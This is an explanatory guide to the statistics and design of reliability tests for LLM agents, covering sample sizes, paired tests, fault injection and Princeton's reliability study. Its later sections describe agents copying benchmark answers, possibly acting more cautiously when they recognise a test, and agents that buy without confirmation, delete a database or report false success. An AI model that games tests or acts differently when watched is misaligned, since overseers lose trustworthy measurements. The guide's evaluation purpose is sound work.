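Running both conditions on the same tasks and analysing the results in pairs reduces these numbers, because hard tasks lower both rates and their effect cancels out in the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on shared questions and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. For the fall from 90% to 85%, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results reduces the number from 683 to about 347. Pairing doesn't reduce the number when a single task is repeated, because the task's difficulty never varies.

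A paired test uses only the tasks whose results differ with and without the perturbation. If a perturbation turns five successes into failures and no failures into successes, chance would produce a result this one-sided in 6.25% of experiments, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. With six such changes, the figure is 3.1%. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) uses this minimum of six to show that 60 tasks can't establish an effect smaller than 10 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes 157 tasks if all the changes go in one direction.

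Agents rarely meet that condition. If two sets of runs are independent, with success rates of 90% and 85%, then by chance 13.5% of pairs go from success to failure and 8.5% go from failure to success. The tester has to detect the 5-point difference despite these chance changes, so 157 is too few for most perturbation tests.

Making several comparisons also increases the risk of a false alarm. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests changes to agents' tools, corrects for this with the Holm procedure. For six comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 6, the next no more than 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on until one fails. At the strictest threshold, detecting the 5-point fall would take about 1,050 independent runs per condition instead of 683. Additional baseline runs are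 especially useful because all six perturbations are compared with the same baseline.

### Eight runs of one task are not eight tasks

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty, according to the documentation of the software library *evalci* (2026). The tester should instead treat each task, with all its runs, as one unit.

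*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) estimates how much the difference between two conditions depends on the choice of cases. It runs 40 tax cases five times each under every condition and averages the five runs of each case. It then draws 40 cases at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two conditions. Repeating this draw 1,000 times gives a range for the difference. The paper still calls its 200 runs per condition a pilot.

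*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) compared two memory systems for programming agents in 180 pairs of runs on 60 tasks. Only the first system passed in 21 pairs, and only the second passed in 15. Grouping the runs by task gave a p-value of 0.52, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. Treating the 180 pairs as independent would have given about 0.40. Both analyses lead to the same conclusion here, but in a closer case they could lead to different ones.

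The suite of 50 tasks and eight repeats has 400 runs in each condition. Suppose a perturbation lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. If the perturbation harms every task about equally, the measured drop has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the suite will detect it about 86% of the time. If it makes about one task in 18 fail every time and leaves the others alone, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the suite will detect the drop only about a third of the time. Running 400 tasks once each would take the same number of runs and reduce the standard error in the second case to 1.9 points.

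### When the baseline is low

The ratio R, which is accuracy under a perturbation divided by baseline accuracy, becomes unreliable when the agent rarely succeeds. One agent may fall from 45 successes in 50 runs to 36, and another from 10 to 8. Both have an R of 0.8, but the second reflects a difference of only two successes.

Capping R at 1 biases it downward. If a perturbation has no effect, chance variation puts the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap lowers only the high values. With 50 runs per condition, an unaffected agent with a true success rate of 90% has an average R of about 0.97. If its true rate is 20%, the average is about 0.87, so a harmless change seems to eliminate about 13% of the agent's successes.

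Zheng and colleagues report the difference in percentage points instead. This avoids dividing by a small number, but an agent that succeeds in 20% of runs can't lose more than 20 points, so a weak agent may look robust.

A very low baseline can make a perturbation test pointless, because a harmful change can only cause failures in tasks the agent would otherwise complete. If an agent completes only five of 50 tasks at baseline, the change can turn at most five successes into failures, which is too few for a paired test with one run per task to confirm the harm. Sethi describes a related problem with a method meant to correct wrong answers. The model had already answered 56 of 60 mathematics problems correctly, so the method could repair at most four, fewer than the required six.

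The best tasks for measuring a loss are therefore those the agent usually completes. The tester should choose them from separate baseline runs, because the agent will probably do worse the next time on tasks picked after one lucky success, even if nothing changes. The report should give the success counts for both conditions, the number of tasks that went from success to failure, and the number that went from failure to success.

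### Counting the runs that tested something

A suite can contain fewer useful tests than it appears to if the planned change doesn't reach the agent. In an extreme example from Sethi, three methods that replace an answer when they detect low confidence replaced none on the 60 mathematics problems, so the comparison couldn't show whether replacing answers helps.

Silent faults need a stricter count, because an agent can only be blamed for ignoring evidence it had already seen. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one fault made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent might check the reservation, see that it was unchanged, and announce the change anyway, or it might announce the change before checking. Both runs contain the same false statement, but the agent ignored evidence only in the first.

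He and colleagues ran 1,191 tests with four such faults. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. It saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Using information despite contrary evidence and failing to check it first are both weaknesses, but they need different repairs. The tester should therefore count the two kinds of run separately and plan enough runs to have a useful number of each.

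### Criteria set before the test

For each scenario, AWS recommends writing down which fallback should start, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take. AWS calls an experiment without such criteria "an interesting demo". Writing the criteria before the test prevents an owner from lowering the standard after a disappointing result.

A criterion should account for uncertainty. Bhardwaj uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the booking agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs when the first search times out. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval, 83% to 94%, includes 85%. With 270 in 300, the agent passes because the interval is 86% to 93%. With 240 in 300, it fails because the interval is 75% to 84%.

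A criterion can also limit how much worse the results may get. *Callability Is Not Operability* set a margin of 0.10 in advance for one of its measures and tested whether the new tools were worse by more than that. This test suits an owner who wants to show that a change is harmless. Finding no significant difference in a small test isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real loss.

Sequential testing can save runs by letting the tester stop early under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the owner wants to accept an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reject one that succeeds 80% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error in each case. A score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and each failure by 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. The agent passes if the score reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19 or below. Passing takes at least 25 runs, if all are successes, and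 failing takes at least five, if all are failures.

Bhardwaj reports that this kind of test reduced the number of runs by 78%, and claims savings of 100% for tests that analyse recorded runs. Tests on recorded runs are useful for checking old trajectories against a new rule, but they can't show what the agent will do after its owner changes the prompt or the model.

### Harness failures and agent failures

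Some runs fail because of faults the tester didn't intend, such as a crash of the test database. UIUC Kang Lab's checklist includes checking that the test stops or handles the error properly if a service becomes unavailable.

The tester should decide in advance which failures make a run invalid. An outage of the simulated airline that the injector didn't cause is a good reason to repeat a run, but a crash of the harness that customers will use is not, because that harness is part of the product. The tester has to apply the rule to successful runs too, and should report how many runs it removed from each condition. Running the script that solves every task, both before and after each batch, helps show whether the environment was working.

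The suite also needs real isolation, because Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Small checks and full suites

An owner who changes a prompt five times a day can't run 2,800 tests each time. The cheapest checks are scripts that test the spending cap, the retry code and the protection against double charges in seconds, without using a language model. About 60 baseline runs can then catch a large drop in the success rate, though not a small one.

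The next group of tests comes from past incidents. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends turning known failures into regression tests that run automatically on every change in behaviour and block a release if the agent gets worse. If the booking agent once charged a customer twice after a lost reply, the test should deliberately drop the same reply, because waiting for that to happen by chance would take many more runs.

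The same guidance divides failures into three groups, which can be used to find gaps in a suite. Failures of a single component, such as a timeout, are the easiest to test. Failures of coordination include lost messages and agents that wait for each other forever. AWS considers the third group, changes in the business around the agent, the most often missed. For example, a seat hold may expire while a manager takes two days to approve the booking, even though every tool works.

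Strands Agents recommends comparing token use between baseline runs and runs with faults. A sharp rise suggests too many retries, and a sharp fall suggests that the agent gives up too early. Every run provides a token count, so it can reveal a change in behaviour before the success rate does, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

The full suite should run before a release and whenever the model or harness changes. AWS advises monthly fault tests outside the live system and quarterly exercises in which staff respond to deliberate failures in a realistic copy of it. For the booking agent, such an exercise would show whether anyone reads its message that a customer has paid but has no ticket.

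### The tests on one page

The minimum run counts below assume independent runs, so a suite that repeats a few tasks needs more runs. The 100 runs for silent faults are enough to estimate a rate to within about 10 percentage points.

| Test | Change | Expectation | Measure | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None | Same result every time | Success rate and pass^k | 5 per task to find erratic tasks; 299 without a failure to claim a rate below 1% |
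| Input reordering | Order of flights, tools or constraints | Same result in every order | Success rate for each order | 20 in each of 5 orders, which reveals only large effects |
| Tool removal | One tool missing or always failing | Use a permitted substitute, deliver a part, or stop and report | False success rate and needless surrender rate | 59 impossible and 59 solvable runs, without an error, to put each rate below 5% |
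| Explicit fault | A timeout or error at a chosen call | Recover if the fault clears, otherwise stop safely | Recovery rate, extra calls and fall from baseline | 197 per condition for a 10-point fall; 683 for 5 points |
| Silent fault | Plausible but wrong or incomplete data | Check the data, then correct or report it | Share of runs that adopt the wrong data | 100 in which the agent saw the evidence before using the data |
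| Budget exhaustion | A limit too low for the whole task | Stop before doing harm and report honestly | Charges without a booking, false claims and overrun | 299 without a harmful result at the most dangerous limit |
| Partial execution | A stop between two side effects | Each intended effect happens exactly once, or a person takes over | Duplicate charges and completed recoveries | 299 without a duplicate at each stopping point |
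| Combination | Two changes that hinder the same recovery | The safest result still possible | Harmful results that neither change causes alone | 59 without a harmful result for each pair |

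## Do more capable models make these tests unnecessary?

So far, reliability has only partly kept up with capability, and some of the failures in these tests don't come from the model. The owner might still do better to wait for the next model than to build a full suite if that model will cope with timeouts, missing tools and interrupted runs, because the suite is expensive and much of its evidence no longer applies when the owner changes the model.

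### The case that capability is enough

A model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind should also make fewer when a search times out or returns flights in an unusual order. A high average success rate also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that succeeds in every run is perfectly consistent. If it succeeds in 99% of runs on average, its pass^5 must be at least 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95%, however its failures are spread over the tasks. With an average of 80%, the guaranteed minimum is only 33%.

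Some evidence suggests that more capable models will make these tests unnecessary. In Li's experiments, the strongest models rarely duplicated an action after a simple lost reply, while two weaker models did so much more often. Newer models also break fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* results pages show that the first model, released in March 2024, followed all the rules in only 36% of its τ-bench tasks, while the second, released in December 2025, did so in 95%. If this trend continues, the weakness that reliability suites measure will soon be gone.

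### Why it may not be enough

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. An accuracy score below 100% doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. A high score on the original wording of a task also doesn't show how the agent performs when a customer words it differently.

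Owners also give better models longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a five-step booking in 95% of runs, but a 100-step task in only 37%. An owner who trusts a new model may also stop having a person check its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but not an acceptable autonomous system.

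A success rate also applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it. Suppose the reply from the payment service gets lost in one of every 1,000 bookings, and the agent always charges the card again when this happens. It could still succeed in 99% of bookings, but with 10,000 bookings a month, about 10 customers would pay twice.

Some failures are beyond any model's control. In Li's experiments, even the strongest models often repeated a request that was delayed and took effect later, and the best remedy was an idempotency key. Tests of idempotency keys, spending caps and retry code would be necessary even with a perfect model, because they test the harness and the outside services.

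A more capable model can handle a particular condition worse than a less capable one. When a search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost always answered from memory, while three smaller models usually declined.

### How the Princeton study compared models

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is the most direct test of whether reliability improves with capability. It compares 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

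Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. The researchers ran every task five times unchanged. They also tested five paraphrases of each task, injected faults into tool calls and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of three scores between 0 and 1:

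- consistency, which combines how similar the results, the paths and the costs are across runs;
- robustness, which averages the share of accuracy that the agent keeps with faults, format changes and paraphrases;
- predictability, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and its result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

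### What the scores show

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although all the newly added models were noticeably more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability is easier to achieve on τ-bench because it is a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, while agents on GAIA use the open web. The booking agent's environment is closer to τ-bench, so its owner has somewhat more reason to expect improvement from a new model.

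The table shows some of the GAIA scores from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. The rows for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku are the ones that are consistent with those models' τ-bench scores and their published averages over both benchmarks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency of results | Robustness to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
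| The most reliable overall | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The second least accurate | 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The second least accurate agent has nearly the same overall reliability as the most accurate one, despite answering only a third as many questions correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. But Claude 3 Haiku's results are as consistent as those of the most accurate agent mainly because it nearly always fails, and repeated failure on a task counts as consistency in the scoring.

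A fairer comparison is how likely an agent is to fail on a question after succeeding on it. With five runs per question, a consistency of 0.84 means that about 10% of pairs of runs on the same question had different results. In half of these, or 5% of all pairs, the first run succeeded and the second failed. The most accurate agent succeeded in 79% of its runs, so its chance of failing after a success was 5 ÷ 79, or about 6%. For Claude 3 Haiku, the chance was 5 ÷ 13, or about 39%. By this measure, the more capable agent was much more reliable.

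Paraphrased questions separated the models more than injected faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults were injected, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. The harness may have cleared many of the faults before the agents saw them. With paraphrased questions, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy.

These paraphrases imitate hurried users. GPT-4o wrote them, with instructions to keep all the information. One turns a formal question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The study describes an automatic filter for formatting problems and very short texts, but no human check that the meaning stayed the same. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from paraphrases that dropped a detail. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little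 accuracy with paraphrases, perhaps because the tools leave fewer ways to act on a misunderstanding.

### Do better models know when they will fail?

An owner could tolerate an unreliable agent if it gave a warning before it failed. The booking agent could then hand uncertain bookings to a person.

Newer models' reported confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did, so when they report 80% confidence, they are more likely to be right about 80% of the time. But Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, newer models' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the most recent models it was worse.

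The study measures this by taking pairs of one success and one failure and calculating the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so an agent that reports the same high confidence every time scores badly. That is fair for this purpose, because the owner can't use identical confidence scores to decide which bookings to check.

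On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at indicating which results to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### How much depends on the choice of score

In the published GAIA scores, capability and reliability are more closely related than the flat trend suggests. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

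Much of this comes from predictability, which rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at judging whether its answers are right. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a predictability of 0.43 if it is right 30% of the time, and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time. That increase alone would raise its overall reliability by 0.13, most of the gap between the best and worst agents on GAIA. If the average includes only consistency and robustness, its correlation with accuracy falls to about 0.42, which could easily be due to chance with 15 agents. The agent that answered 25.7% of the questions correctly would then rank second.

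The scale also makes progress in reliability look smaller than it is. On GAIA, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.85, while accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%. But the best reliability score is 0.15 short of perfect, about half the worst score's shortfall of 0.31. That is still a smaller improvement than in accuracy, where the failure rate falls by about three quarters, from 87% to 21%.

No choice of weights would suit every owner. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should give varied answers, so its owner might leave consistency out of the average. For the booking agent, the separate scores are more useful than the average, because good robustness to faults doesn't make up for unpredictable charges.

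The study has other limits too:

- It used one harness for each benchmark, and another could give the same models different scores.
- With only 26 τ-bench tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points if half of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore mean little.
- The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models kept their default settings. Some differences between older and newer models may come from these settings.
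- GPT-4o judged whether agents had broken rules. The decline in violations is large, but a judging model can miss some of them.

The trend data also end in May 2026, and according to the tracker, Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. An owner who wants to use a newer model can't assume that it follows the trend and has to test it.

### Do good results predict good service?

Even a reliable measurement is useful to an owner only if agents that do well in the test also do well with customers. Checking this requires, for the same agents, test results from before release and a record of failures afterwards.

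In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) came closest to the teams that might have such records. They interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed or pilot systems. But 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of versions on live users. The study therefore has no test scores to compare with later incidents.

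It also shows why the comparison would be difficult. Among the systems whose developers answered the question, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could only read data, or could write only in a test environment. An agent with poor test results may do less harm under such restrictions than an agent with good results whose owner has lifted them.

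Some teams also learn about their agent's mistakes late. One team, whose agent prepared insurance approvals, learned about them only through financial losses or delays for patients.

The interviews also included a warning that a newer model can break an agent that worked before, because prompts and harnesses often depend on how one particular model behaves. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones. The interviews can't show how common this is now, because they took place in 2025 and the participants came largely through the researchers' own networks.

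Rabanser and colleagues match known incidents to their measures. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and they argue that testing whether agents ask before paying would have revealed the problem. They reach similar conclusions about an agent from the software company Replit, which deleted a company's database, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice.

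This shows that the measures cover real kinds of failure, but not that they predict failures. Nobody had scored these agents before the incidents, and with twelve measures to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits an incident after the fact. The comparison also leaves out agents that would have scored just as badly and caused no incident.

Incident reports rarely include the number of tasks the agent performed, so Pan, Hong and Xie use them to classify causes of failure but not to calculate failure rates. Three double charges would be alarming in 1,000 bookings but might not be in a million.

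The owner of the booking agent can make this comparison on a small scale. Suppose the failure rate in the tests is 1%, and the owner checks 1,000 randomly chosen live bookings with the same oracle. If the tests represent the service well, the owner should find about 10 failures, and more than 17 would be unlikely. Finding 30 would mean the test suite is missing something that happens to real customers.

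### Faults that nobody planned

One reason for a mismatch is that testers can only inject faults they have thought of. Arize's *Agent reliability* describes a voice agent that booked rides for Uber. A mother asked for a ride to San Francisco airport while her child said they wanted pizza, and the agent started to change the route to a restaurant. Tests before release had missed this problem, and the company noticed it because conversations that normally took four or five turns stretched to 15 or 20.

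This is a single story from a company that sells monitoring software, so it can't show how often tests miss such failures. But it shows that monitoring can reveal a fault that nobody predicted. Similarly, a sudden rise in the booking agent's calls per booking would be worth investigating, even if every test still passed.

Rabanser and colleagues left out changes such as new versions of a tool's interface and reorganised databases. They recommend repeating tests regularly, because the tools can change while the agent stays the same.

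### Suites that developers optimise against

A test also becomes less informative when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose the owner tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 85%, and runs each one 100 times. Some will score higher than others by chance, and the best score will be about 90% on average. If the owner reports that score, it will be about five points too high. Running the chosen prompt again on tasks that weren't used to choose it removes this error.

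Training or repairing an agent against the suite can cause a more lasting problem, because the agent may learn to handle only the faults the suite injects. If the search always times out on the first call, a developer can add a rule to repeat the first search. The agent will then pass, but it may still fail when the second search or the payment times out. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising a reliability score without repairing the underlying weakness can create a false sense of security. They recommend generating new task variations, with different field names, response formats and faults, instead of reusing a fixed set.

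### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Rabanser and colleagues inspected their own GAIA harness and found that the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. The agent could also open a file that held the correct answer, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The researchers removed the name and the answers and blocked common sites that host them.

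An agent that looks up the answers to a test gets a misleading accuracy score. It may also look more robust than it is, because a copied answer stays the same however the tester words the question. More capable models may be better at finding such shortcuts, in which case tests would overstate accuracy and robustness more as models improve.

The leaked name is weaker evidence, since it shows that agents could have recognised the test but not that they behaved differently because of it. To check for a change in behaviour, the booking agent's tester can run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User" and an airline called "Example Air", and one with realistic names and fares. If the agent is more likely to ask for confirmation before charging the card in the first version, its test results make it look more careful than it will be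 with customers.
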